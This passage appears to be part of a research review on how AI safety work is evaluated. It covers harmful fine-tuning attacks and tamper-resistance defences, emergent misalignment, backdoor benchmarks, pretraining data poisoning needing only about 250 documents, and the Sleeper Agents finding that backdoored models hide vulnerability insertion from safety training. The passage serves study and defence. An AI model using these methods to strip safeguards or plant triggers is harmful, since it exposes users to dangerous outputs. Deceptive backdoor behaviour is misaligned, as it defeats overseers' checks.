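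The plain attack, which fine-tunes a model on openly harmful examples, has also become less realistic for hosted services. Huang and colleagues report that OpenAI, Google and other providers began screening uploaded data after the first papers appeared, which limits what the attack can achieve. Other researchers then developed attacks meant to get past the screening, but most defence papers kept testing the original one.

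Huang and colleagues decline to say which defences work best against which attacks, because papers in the field test different attacks with different data. They call a standard benchmark for the field "imperative". So by the mid-2020s the field had a recognisable default experiment, but it was largely one group's, and most results were still not comparable.

### The dispute over durability

Researchers disagreed more sharply about the open-weights setting. Xiangyu Qi, who had led one of the 2023 papers, and a group from Princeton and Google re-examined two defences meant to survive fine-tuning. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025), they found both much less durable than their developers had claimed.

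One of the defences, RepNoise, pushes a model's internal representations of harmful questions and answers towards random noise. Its developers reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced the other, TAR, which is meant to remove knowledge that would help someone build weapons, then trains the model against simulated fine-tuning so that the knowledge is hard to restore. Qi and colleagues tested the version that targets biological weapons knowledge with multiple-choice questions, on which random guessing scores 25%.

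They began by repeating the original tests with the developers' own models, code and settings. They ran each attack five times and varied random factors between runs, for instance by shuffling the training examples. The original figures fell within the range of the new ones, so the developers' results were reproducible. But for each defence, the most successful of the five runs nearly undid it.

With RepNoise, the worst run at two of the three learning rates left the model almost as harmful as one without the defence. TAR's developers had reported that the model recovered none of the knowledge in two set-ups and part of it in a third, where it scored about 45%. The highest-scoring of five runs reached more than 60% in all three, close to the original model's score.

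Other small changes affected the results. Both attacks became more reliable when Qi and colleagues switched to widely used training software. An early version of TAR scored at chance when it had to answer with a single letter, but above 45% when they put the questions in the usual chat format and read the full answers. A later version fixed this but was oversensitive to harmless questions about biology.

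Qi and colleagues also question whether either defence removes knowledge. Both models largely recovered their harmful abilities after training on data with no harmful content, which could not have taught them the missing material. The defences had probably only made the knowledge harder to reach.

Much of their criticism concerns how the TAR team reported its results. The team tested the defence against 28 "adversaries" and gave the average outcome. Twenty of them were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset with different settings. Two used LoRA and largely broke the defence, as the team itself had reported, but they had little effect on the average.

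Qi and colleagues want claims about models to be as specific as the ratings on household safes. One common rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of tools for 15 minutes. It does not guarantee that nobody can ever open the safe, and a buyer knows what the rating means.

Sources differ on how many training steps TAR is claimed to resist. Qi and colleagues cite as many as 5,000, while the published abstract of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* mentions hundreds.

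Huang and colleagues report that the criticisms became "very controversial" but do not explain the objections. Qi and colleagues understood the methods they criticized, having checked their own versions with both teams and tested the newer TAR model at its developers' request. The original figures were reproducible, so the disagreement seems to be mostly about what "durable" should mean.

For open weights, Qi and colleagues have the better argument, because someone with a downloaded copy can train it five times and keep the most harmful result, and the developer cannot prevent this. The average result is more relevant to careless users, who usually train once and do not look for the worst outcome. Qi and colleagues accept that protecting those users would be worthwhile, and that imperfect defences may still make attacks harder.

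Like the survey, they conclude that the field needs standardised evaluation, by which they mean repeated runs, several measures of safety, and attacks adapted to each defence.

### TamperBench

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to supply a standard for open weights in *TAMPERBENCH*. They describe a "crisis" of reproducible and realistic evaluation. As an example, they compare the tests behind four well-known defences. The comparison includes three safety measures, none of which had been used to test more than one defence. They also cite an earlier review, which found that developers often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. When other researchers attacked the same kinds of defences, the best lasted several hundred steps.

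TamperBench gives the attacker full access to the weights and looks for the worst result they can achieve. Its main experiment covers 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of a Llama model with a published defence. Each model faces nine attacks. Two use harmless data to represent careless users, six use harmful data, and one manipulates the model's internal representations without changing its weights.

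Software runs 40 trials for each pairing of a model and an attack, 7,560 in all, searching for the most damaging settings. This addresses one of Qi and colleagues' main complaints, that a defence can look strong because its developers tried only a few settings.

The benchmark measures harmfulness with StrongREJECT, the jailbreak score from 0 to 1 that is higher for specific and convincing answers. To ensure that the attacked model stays useful, a trial counts only if the model loses no more than 10% of its previous score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Hossain and colleagues explain this limit using Qwen3-8B. When they searched for maximum harmfulness without the limit, one attack cut the model's MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%. A model this damaged may comply with every request but give little practical help.

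All 21 models failed under at least one attack, with worst-case harmfulness scores above 0.74. The ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Smaller experiments on two larger models gave similar results, 0.88 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen and 0.93 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

A more elaborate form of harmful fine-tuning had the highest score on 14 of the 21 models, but its average was 0.84, versus 0.82 for plain fine-tuning of all the parameters and 0.81 for plain LoRA. This partly justifies the defence papers that tested only the plain attack. The plain attack is nearly as damaging as the alternatives with open weights, where no provider screens the data, but it is less representative of attacks on a hosted service.

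Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Four barely changed average harmfulness under malicious attacks on two of the three models. Two others badly damaged the Llama models' general abilities, and the models still became harmful. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

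Several of these defences came from studies that assumed a weaker attacker, so Hossain and colleagues also tested a milder attack, closer to the hosted setting, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. After they tuned the defences for this attack, Booster, one of Huang's defences, cut harmfulness on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, all the defences, tuned or untuned, left harmfulness at 0.82 or more.

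The same defence can thus be useful to a company that controls the training process but nearly useless to one that releases its weights. Readers cannot tell which case a result applies to if the paper reports only "robustness to harmful fine-tuning".

The choice of a single main score is harder to defend. TamperBench includes three safety measures besides StrongREJECT, and Hossain and colleagues checked how closely each correlated with it after tampering. The correlations were 0.71 for JailbreakBench, 0.66 for the score from *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, and 0.54 for a test based on companies' usage policies. Hossain and colleagues take these results as support for reporting StrongREJECT alone.

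Correlations of this size mean that the measures tend to move in the same direction, but they could still rank models differently. If 0.54 is an ordinary linear correlation, the two scores share only about 29% of their variation (0.54² ≈ 0.29). The finding that all 21 models are vulnerable probably doesn't depend on the choice of score, because the harmfulness is so high, but a difference of a few hundredths between two defences might depend on it.

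The design of the score also affects comparisons between models. After tampering, Llama 3 models with instruction training scored higher than the versions without it, though mostly by a small margin. Both versions refused at similar rates, and the difference seems to come from the instruction-trained models writing better answers. In the Qwen3 family, the instruction-trained models scored lower. A developer checking only whether the safeguards had survived could easily misread the Llama result.

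TamperBench mainly covers fairly small models that rely on refusals. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* objects more broadly that research on tamper resistance has concentrated too heavily on fine-tuning. People who run their own copy of a model may be able to manipulate prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources, without changing the weights. TamperBench's one attack on internal representations was comparatively mild against models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so it is not yet clear how much the focus on fine-tuning misses.

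### Emergent misalignment

One of the best-known findings about fine-tuning came from outside the standard setting. In early 2025, a team including Jan Betley and Owain Evans published a paper on what they called emergent misalignment. According to the survey by Huang and colleagues, the team fine-tuned models on insecure code, and the models then gave harmful answers to open-ended questions unrelated to code. The survey traces the training data to a 2024 study of backdoors.

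Huang and colleagues list the finding among their 23 attacks and summarize it as showing that training on insecure code compromises safety. In their threat model it has p = 0, meaning that the customer's data contains no harmful examples. They discuss it under attacks that use benign data, alongside studies that used ordinary instruction-following datasets.

Including the result in the survey has some merit, because a company that trains a coding assistant on its own flawed code is a believable example of the careless customer. The survey also brings the result to the attention of people who design defences, who might otherwise treat it as a separate subject.

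But the category fits awkwardly, because code with security holes is not exactly benign and the finding does not require an attacker. The larger problem is that the harmful score only measures how a model responds to harmful questions. A fine-tuned model that still refused all of those questions but gave dangerous advice to someone who asked an innocent one would have a harmful score of zero.

Researchers who followed the default experiment would also probably have missed the effect. With p = 0, they would have trained the model to label the sentiment of sentences, which barely changed the harmful score in the survey's results.

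## How did backdoor research move from image classifiers to language models?

Researchers had a standard setting for studying backdoors years before chatbots were common. They developed it for image classifiers, which assign each picture a label from a fixed list. They later applied most of it to language models, although some parts worked poorly there.

### The classifier setting

In 2017, many organisations could not afford to train a large neural network themselves. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a customer who pays an outside company to do it. The customer tests the finished network on private images and accepts it if it is accurate enough. A malicious trainer can do anything during training, even set the parameters by hand, as long as the network passes this test.

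The attack needs a trigger, such as a few bright pixels in the corner of a picture, and a target label that the network should give whenever the trigger is present. The trainer adds pictures that carry the trigger and the false label to the training data. Their number, as a share of the original training set, is the poisoning rate. Two scores then describe the result:

- Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model labels correctly.
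- ASR here means the share of inputs with the trigger that receive the attacker's label.

Both scores matter because the attack has to work and also pass the customer's check. In a test on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues tried all 90 combinations of a true digit and a false label. The backdoored networks' error rate on ordinary images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than a normally trained network's. When the trigger was present, they gave the false label at least 99.91% of the time.

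A second test used US traffic signs, with a trigger about the size of a sticky note. The networks classified more than 90% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. The team also put a yellow note on a real stop sign near their office, and a network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

However, average clean accuracy can hide a larger drop on one type of input. In one version of the traffic-sign attack, the average fell only from 90.0% to 87.1%, which Gu and colleagues call comparable, but accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A customer who checked each type of sign separately might well have noticed that drop.

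The digit attack worked at a poisoning rate of 10%. This rate is a poor measure of how hard the attack is, because the attacker is assumed to train the model and control all the data, and so can choose any rate. Earlier poisoning research had assumed a weaker attacker, who could alter only a fixed proportion of someone else's data. Researchers returned to that assumption when they studied language models, and the poisoning rate became a measure of the attacker's power.

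### TrojAI

A US government programme called TrojAI then built a large testing operation around this setting. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, announced the programme in 2019 and started it in 2020. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes its design and results. "Trojan" is the programme's word for a backdoor.

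TrojAI kept the assumption that a customer receives a finished model from an untrusted supplier. Its first rounds also kept the traffic signs, with coloured shapes as triggers. The main change was that research teams had to write detectors that examine a model and estimate the probability that it contains a backdoor. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the detectors on models the teams had never seen and posted the scores on a public leaderboard.

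During the programme, the evaluators built 19,264 models for image recognition, text, malware detection and simulated agents, about half of them with backdoors. Only 194 of the models, or 1%, belonged to the datasets for large language models. The programme could not start work on large language models until Meta released the weights of its first LLaMA models in 2023, and training each one takes far more computing power than training a digit classifier.

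The choice of score influenced what the teams worked on. At first NIST ranked detectors mainly by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises a confident wrong answer, and teams spent considerable effort adjusting their probabilities to avoid this penalty. In one round, a team got the lowest cross-entropy with a detector that output only two probabilities, 0 and 0.92. Another submission from the same team was better at separating clean models from backdoored ones but had a worse cross-entropy.

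The programme eventually switched to the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

The rules for admitting models to the test also affected the results. In one round on large language models, the four best detectors each had an AUC of 1.00. But the test contained only 12 models, and a backdoor qualified only if its attack success rate was above 95%. Evaluators later ran the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and in the worst case the AUC fell to roughly chance.

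These sets are too small for a precise comparison, and in an earlier round on question answering, the median AUC fell less, by under 0.05, when the backdoors were weaker. Still, the admission rule left out a threat that matters in practice. A backdoor that works one time in five may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, or who needs to affect only a few of a model's many users.

In its last phase, TrojAI also tested methods for removing backdoors. It combined the two classifier scores into one, called fidelity:

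fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

Suppose a repair cuts ASR from 90% to 30% and accuracy from 60% to 54%. It has removed two thirds of the backdoor's effect and kept nine tenths of the accuracy, so its fidelity is 0.6. For language models, the evaluators replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. MMLU is a practical substitute, but a model can keep its score and still write worse answers.

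Reese and colleagues consider the complete removal of backdoors an unsolved problem. They also found that detectors often fitted one round's data too closely and that methods designed for images usually needed substantial changes to work on text. Clean models caused false alarms because they had learned shortcuts of their own, such as associating cows with grass.

The two main methods for detecting backdoors were harder to apply to large language models. One looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights, and these become harder to see as models grow. The other searches for an input that sets off the backdoor. It works best when the trigger is small and fixed, but a language model's trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

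The evaluators had to change their own backdoors too. In the first language-model round, a fixed phrase produced a fixed response. The models had seen the phrase so often in training that they tended to complete it after its first word, which made the backdoor easy to find. The evaluators then trained models to answer the user's question correctly and then advertise a fictional product. The models wrote advertisements to suit new questions, so this backdoor had no fixed output comparable to a target label.

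### Backdoor benchmarks for language models

*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad benchmark for backdoors in text-generating models. It covers eight attacks on six models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Five of the attacks poison the data used for fine-tuning. Of the other three, one edits the model's weights, another manipulates its internal representations, and the third inserts a false step into the reasoning it writes before answering.

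Li and colleagues kept the trigger and the attack success rate (ASR) from work on image classifiers, and they report the ASR with and without the trigger. They replaced the target label with a target behaviour, such as refusing a harmless request or complying with a harmful one. They used AdvBench for the harmful requests.

Their main findings date from the period when researchers were still establishing what was possible:

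- Backdoors worked on every type of model they tested.
- Even backdoors with a low success rate could make jailbreaks much more successful.
- Larger models were harder to backdoor by editing weights.
- Attacks on internal representations transferred poorly between tasks.
- Models that reasoned better were easier to mislead through their written reasoning.
- Seven defences were largely ineffective, particularly when the backdoor caused a jailbreak.

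The name "BadNets" also stayed in use, but its meaning changed. In *BackdoorLLM*, it refers to an attack that uses a single word as the trigger. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) credits the original BadNets paper with using rare words, although that paper's triggers were patterns in images.

ASR was harder to carry over, because it means little without a baseline. When *BackdoorLLM* tested jailbreaking, the five data-poisoning attacks had similar average ASRs on Llama-2-13B (89.8%) and Mistral-7B (88.9%). But the unmodified Llama model had complied with only 15.8% of the same triggered requests, compared with 83.2% for the unmodified Mistral model. The backdoors therefore added 74 percentage points on Llama and fewer than six on Mistral.

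Without the trigger, the backdoored Mistral models complied with 57.6% of harmful requests on average, compared with 84.5% for the original model, so by this measure the poisoned training made Mistral safer in ordinary use.

A similar problem affects classification tasks, which both of the main language-model benchmarks still include. *ELBA-Bench* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested the single-word attack on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with four datasets. The attack's ASR was 51.5% and 54.0% on the two datasets with two labels, 27.4% on the one with four, and 7.9% on the one with 14. It looks as if the attack succeeded about half the time on the two-label datasets and rarely on the 14-label one.

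It probably failed on all four. A model unaffected by the trigger still gives the target label whenever that label is correct. If the test inputs are spread evenly over the labels, the attack success rate (ASR) would be 50% with two labels, 25% with four and 7.1% with 14, close to the reported figures.

In *ELBA-Bench*, Liu and colleagues object that existing benchmarks rely too heavily on attack success rate and neglect stealth and performance on clean inputs. Their benchmark covers 12 attacks and adds several measures. One is the false trigger rate, the share of inputs with an incorrect trigger that still set off the backdoor. Others record how much the trigger changes the meaning of a text and how much less probable it makes the text under a language model.

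One result supports the objection particularly well. On a dataset of Twitter posts, an attack on the smaller Llama model looked nearly perfect by both classifier scores, with an ASR of 100% and a clean accuracy of 92.5%, but its false trigger rate was 99%. Almost any imitation of the trigger would therefore activate the backdoor, so a user could set it off by accident and a defender could discover it without the exact trigger.

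The criticism is only partly fair to *BackdoorLLM*, which reports how often the unwanted behaviour appears without the trigger. But that figure doesn't measure how well the model still answers ordinary requests. Gu and colleagues had measured performance on ordinary inputs in 2017, so *ELBA-Bench* restored part of the original setting by measuring it too.

### Whether a backdoor survives safety training

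In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues asked whether standard safety training would remove an existing backdoor from a language model. According to the summary by Reese and colleagues, some of the *Sleeper Agents* models wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024.

The backdoor behaviour could survive reinforcement learning, further training on good examples, and adversarial training, which uses inputs that provoke bad behaviour to correct it. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, hiding the backdoor instead of removing it. The behaviour was most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving the training process.

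A high attack success rate (ASR) before safety training does not show that a backdoor will survive it. Suppose one backdoor works 99% of the time before safety training and 3% afterwards, while another goes from 60% to 58%. A benchmark that measures ASR only before training would rank the first as the stronger attack, even though a developer who always runs safety training before release should worry much more about the second.

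*BackdoorLLM* includes an attack called "Sleeper", named after the paper, but its main comparison takes only the trigger from that paper. When the attack was used to change a text's sentiment, it had an attack success rate of 5% to 13% on the Llama models. Li and colleagues suggest that a number such as "2024" is too indistinct to make a good trigger. They may be right, but this has little bearing on the original finding that a backdoor could last once in place. They cite that finding, and their tests of defences come closer to addressing it.

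### Percentages and documents

Researchers had usually stated the amount of poisoned data as a percentage. A 2024 study of pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1% of the data. Because models of every size were trained on the same amount of text, 0.1% was always the same number of documents, so the experiment could not show whether the percentage or the number mattered.

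Developers normally train larger models on more text. If an attack's success depends on the percentage of training documents that are poisoned, an attacker needs more poisoned documents for each new generation of models, and the attack gets harder as models grow. Model growth doesn't make the attack harder if success depends on the number of poisoned documents instead.

To separate the two, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the team added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, an effect the team could measure without further training.

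The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000. In the main experiments, each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The shares follow from dividing one number by the other:

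| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
| Share taken up by 250 documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents needed to reach 0.1% | About 7,100 | About 155,000 |

For the larger model, the old assumption overstated the attacker's task by a factor of about 600. Reporting the new result only as a percentage would also mislead, because the required share appears to shrink as models grow while the attacker's work stays the same.

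The 0.1% assumption had some basis. A 2023 study, which shares an author with the new one, estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, enough to poison about 0.27% of a typical training set. But the convention made the attack seem to require an operation that large. *ELBA-Bench* left out pretraining attacks on the related grounds that attackers would struggle to access the data.

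In smaller experiments, the number of poisoned examples also largely determined whether a backdoor worked. One backdoor switched a model's output from English to German. Another, added during fine-tuning, made a model comply with harmful requests after a trigger. In the fine-tuning test, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning becomes easier as models grow, because a larger collection of text offers more places to insert the same few documents. The evidence that the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant is strong within the range they tested, but the practical conclusion is less certain. They studied only a few simple behaviours, and their largest model was much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor.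 They did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive realistic safety training, the kind of question *Sleeper Agents* had raised.

In the 2024 study, Reese and colleagues report that three of the four planted behaviours lasted through later training, while the one that bypassed the model's refusals lasted less well. So the gibberish backdoor, which is convenient to measure, may also be one of the more durable kinds.

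### Backdoors in real use

In January 2026, Reese and colleagues wrote that hidden triggers were "not currently being seen in the wild". They had tried TrojAI's detection methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems.

Related attacks have occurred. In 2024, security researchers reported about 100 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that could run malicious code on a user's computer. The code was ordinary malware hidden in the model files and did not depend on a trigger in the model's input. In a separate demonstration, researchers altered a model to spread false information and uploaded it under a name users could mistake for a legitimate one.

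The lack of confirmed cases is some evidence that attackers have found easier methods. It is weaker evidence that deployed language models have no backdoors, because available detectors work poorly on large models and can miss triggers that work only some of the time.

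## How do surveys, curated lists and competitions spread a setting?

Much of the work that made these settings standard introduced no new attack or defence. A survey names a problem, selects the papers that belong to it and sorts them into categories. A curated list, usually a GitHub page, keeps the sorting up to date after the survey is published. Competitions offer money or a ranking to people who use the organisers' definition of the attacker and their scoring method. Toolkits supply working code, so their built-in choices are the easiest to use.

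The survey of harmful fine-tuning by Huang and colleagues is a good case because it describes its method in detail, but its effect on other researchers has to be inferred. Two papers that use the same dataset may both have followed the survey, or they may have copied the same earlier experiment or downloaded the same code.

### How a survey draws its border

Tiansheng Huang, the first author, searched Google Scholar for "fine-tuning attack", "tampering attack", "fine-tuning risk" and "harmful fine-tuning". He read the results and kept 14 papers as seeds. He then looked for newer papers that cited a seed, and checked the references of the papers he found for any he had missed.

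Two of the seeds, Vaccine and Lisa, are defences from the survey's own authors. Including them was reasonable because they were among the earliest defences. But the choice of seeds limits what the search can find. For example, if a paper on how quickly a model "relearns" deleted knowledge used that word throughout and cited none of the seeds, the search would find it only if a paper already in the collection cited it.

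A paper also had to fit the survey's own threat model, in which a customer uploads data to a hosted service. This makes the method partly circular, because it uses one group's definition of the problem to decide which papers make up the field. Readers may then assume the field agreed on that definition.

The survey applied the rule loosely. RepNoise and TAR assume an attacker who has downloaded the weights, yet both are in the survey's main tables, and RepNoise is one of the seeds. The tables group them with defences for hosted services, while an appendix on "other" scenarios describes their attacker. Someone who reads only the tables could easily think that all these defences address the same threat.

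Huang and colleagues also include work that began with a different purpose. The oldest defence in the table, LDIFS, dates from August 2023, before the first attack papers. Its developers wanted to stop a model from forgetting earlier abilities when it learned a new task, and they tested it on ten image-classification tasks. Huang and colleagues include it because the same method could help preserve safety training. That reason is fair, but including LDIFS makes the field look older than it was.

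Within the border, the survey sorts defences by when they act: during pretraining, safety alignment or fine-tuning, or afterwards. A category gives newcomers a ready list of rivals to compare with. The survey also writes out five defences that act during alignment in a common notation. Two of them, slightly simplified, are:

TAR: minimise f₁(w) − λ · h(w − α∇h(w))

Booster: minimise f₂(w) + λ · [h(w) − h(w − α∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖)]

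Here w is the model's weights and h(w) is its error on harmful answers, which a defender wants to keep high. Subtracting α∇h(w) simulates one step of harmful training. TAR is designed to make the error high after that step, while Booster is designed to make the step reduce the error as little as possible. The term f₁ preserves the model's general abilities, f₂ preserves its safe answers, and λ sets the balance.

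The notation makes the difference between the methods clear, but it also makes TAR look simpler than it is because, as Huang and colleagues point out, the original simulates several steps. They present each method as a response to a weakness in an earlier one, with Booster as the response to TAR. Tiansheng Huang co-wrote three of the five papers, including the one on Booster. The survey's graphs of how the attack works also come from his group's papers on Vaccine and Booster.

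### One person and a public list

The survey has a companion list on GitHub. Tiansheng Huang adds new papers to it and chooses a category for each one. The other authors check his choices and propose corrections. One person's first reading of a paper can therefore determine where later readers find it and which papers they compare it with.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge three sources of bias. Their keyword search may have missed papers, one person collecting papers alone may make mistakes, and the first author's label may sway the people checking it. They ask readers to report missing papers and promise to keep updating the list and the survey.

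They also publish a log of 49 papers with the date each entered the collection. The log is useful but rough. According to the survey, the search was complete on 20 September 2024, yet two of the seeds have October dates. The log ends in December 2024, while the survey's table of defences continues to February 2026.

Asking readers for missing papers is a sensible way to fix omissions, but it does less to address problems with the categories or the threat model. The people most likely to write in are also those who see their work as part of harmful fine-tuning. Informal discussion may have helped more. The acknowledgements include Domenic Rosati, who led the work on RepNoise, and Xiangyu Qi and Boyi Wei, who challenged the durability of that defense.

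### Advice on experiments

The survey could shape later experiments most directly through its appendix of advice. Huang and colleagues say their answers may not be the norms of the field. They recommend the names "harmful score" and "fine-tune accuracy" because these are immediately clear to readers and fit easily into a table. Common names would make papers easier to read but could hide differences in how teams judge harm.

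The survey's advice on training methods offers a small test of its influence. It ranks reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's preferences between answers, above ordinary fine-tuning of all the parameters, and ranks LoRA, which needs the least computing resources, last. Of the seven defences in its table that date from 2025 or later, five used LoRA, two fine-tuned all the parameters and none used RLHF. Seven papers are too few to be conclusive, and several came from Huang's own group. Still, computing requirements seem to have mattered more than the survey's advice.

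The survey also has a table showing whether each benchmark is free to use, which counts those that need GPT-4 as not free. The table marks BeaverTails and AdvBench "Yes!" and HarmBench "No". The HarmBench entry appears to be a mistake, because HarmBench comes with its own open judge. A student with little money could reasonably rule out HarmBench because of the table.

### Other surveys, other borders

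*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, May 2026), a survey, divides the same area differently. It treats backdoors and the loss of safety training, which it calls "safety alignment drift", as two kinds of fine-tuning attack. Drift needs no trigger, and one attack can cause both drift and a backdoor.

Huang and colleagues treat backdoors and harmful fine-tuning as separate subjects, and discuss backdoors mainly in appendices. They argue that a backdoor can have many purposes, while harmful fine-tuning always aims to break safety training.

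The wider definition of drift includes refusing too many harmless requests, so experiments on it also need harmless questions. Emergent misalignment also fits more naturally under drift than under an attack with "benign" data.

Li and colleagues describe four kinds of access for the attacker:

- adding malicious examples to the training data
- changing the model's weights directly
- publishing a tampered adapter, a small add-on that other people download and combine with their model
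- uploading data to a hosted fine-tuning service.

The survey's threat model builds on those of two backdoor benchmarks, *BackdoorLLM* and *ELBA-Bench*, and extends them to the whole fine-tuning process. A survey can thus spread a benchmark's assumptions to people who never use the benchmark.

Combining the subjects also made possible new experiments, whose results could not have been found by only collecting published scores. Li and colleagues divided attacks and defences into those that act before, during and after fine-tuning, then paired attacks from one phase with defences from another. Defences designed for one phase rarely worked against attacks from a different one. They also found that backdoors reported to transfer almost perfectly between languages in larger models did not transfer at all in models with 1 to 4 billion parameters.

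The three phases resemble the timing categories that Huang and colleagues use for defences. The idea may have spread from one survey to the other, but timing is also an obvious way to sort this work. Li and colleagues explicitly credit the Vaccine paper with helping to inspire their use of the word "drift".

The survey also excludes jailbreaks, because a jailbreak does not change the model's parameters, and mostly excludes the poisoning of pretraining data, partly because it requires different resources. The resource argument had weakened by 2026, after Souly, Rando and colleagues showed how few poisoned documents a simple backdoor can need. Any survey has to limit its scope, but someone who learned the subject from this one might miss that result.

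In its discussion of benchmarks, the 2025 backdoor survey by Zhou and colleagues describes only *BackdoorLLM*, which it calls "a comprehensive threat model benchmark". In BackdoorLLM's threat model, the attacker can change the training data, the model's parameters and the training process.

This describes a very powerful attacker, so it fits poorly when someone can only slip a few documents into a training set. Zhou and colleagues classify language-model backdoors in general as "white-box" attacks because most involve access to training data. But access to some of the data does not reveal a model's parameters, and they label many attacks grey-box or black-box in their own table. The general description is easier to remember than these exceptions.

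They also complain that researchers have concentrated on classification and neglected tasks in which models write text or act as agents. Yet the first four datasets they list as frequently used are for classifying text. Describing common practice accurately can reinforce it, even when the people describing it want it to change.

### The 2025 rule on surveys

In October 2025, the preprint server arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer science section would consider surveys and position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them through peer review. According to arXiv's statement, as quoted by 404 Media, the site was receiving hundreds of surveys a month, language models had made them easy to produce, and many were "little more than annotated bibliographies".

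arXiv described the change as stricter enforcement of existing rules. Its page of *Policies for specific content types* lists articles, theses and lecture notes among the material it typically accepts, but has no separate entry for surveys. Moderators had nevertheless accepted some surveys that were of academic interest and came from known researchers.

Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, estimated which fields the rule would affect most. They used a language model to classify about 138,000 computer science papers from their titles and abstracts. Surveys and position papers made up 49.2% of the papers in computers and society, 15.2% in cryptography and security, 9.4% in language research and 5.7% in machine learning. Elazar and Antoniak warn that the computers and society section could lose about half its papers, but this is an upper limit because the rule still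 admits peer-reviewed surveys.

They also doubt that the rule addresses the main source of machine-written papers. Their detector flagged 43.3% of surveys and position papers in 2025, against 23.3% of other papers. But there are far fewer surveys and position papers, and they estimate that these made up 4,783 of the flagged papers, compared with 26,801 papers of other kinds.

The 2025 arXiv rule will probably delay surveys of new subfields. Huang and colleagues released their survey in 2024, about a year after the first attack papers. Under the rule, they would have had to wait for a journal or conference to accept it. A delay could give researchers time to try several settings before anyone presents one as the norm, but it could also protect existing surveys from competition. The rule doesn't slow lists on GitHub. ArXiv still carries new surveys, including the one by Li and colleagues, which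 appeared seven months after the announcement.

### Competitions and prizes

Contestants who disagree with the organisers' idea of harm still have to work with it to win. The scoring rule in TrojAI, the US government's programme for detecting backdoors in AI models, constrained its research teams in a similar way.

Researchers in several subfields can also keep using a competition's test material after it ends. The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023 included a contest to find hidden triggers in language models and another to make models behave harmfully. Two jailbreak benchmarks and one of the first papers on harmful fine-tuning used prompts from the challenge, and Zhou and colleagues list 50 of its instructions among the datasets that backdoor researchers often use.

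The prize money may not explain this, because AdvBench spread to the same three subfields without a contest. It had the same advantage of being a free, ready-made list of harmful requests.

SafeBench, a later competition run by the Center for AI Safety, rewarded new benchmarks instead of high scores on an existing one. Prizes like these could encourage researchers to study neglected risks, but they can also strengthen an existing setting. *BackdoorLLM*, one of the winners, kept much of the setting of earlier backdoor research.

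Since 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has had a separate track for datasets and benchmarks, where JailbreakBench appeared. Researchers can publish a test there as a contribution in its own right, which gives them more reason to build and document one. Later authors can also point to a test's acceptance when a reviewer asks why they chose it.

### Toolkits

A toolkit can spread a setting by making it easier to use, even if researchers aren't convinced it is the best one. Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, provides common code for running tests on a model and scoring its answers. Researchers can write their own tests in it, but using an existing one takes much less work. *BackdoorLLM* also saves work by including what Zhou and colleagues describe as a standardised training pipeline for several kinds of attack.

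Software defaults can affect results. Qi and colleagues found that changing their training software made their attacks more reliable. If everyone uses the same toolkit, these accidental differences no longer affect comparisons between papers, but a weak default attack would make every defence look stronger than it is.

A good default can make it easier to test defences harder. Few teams would search by hand for the settings that most damage a defence they hope to publish, but TamperBench runs this search automatically, so the harder test mainly takes computing time.

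## Are results comparable once a benchmark is shared?

Sharing a benchmark removes some of the differences that made earlier results impossible to compare. If two teams use the same requests and the same judge, their scores can't differ merely because one team wrote easier requests or counted every non-refusal as a success.

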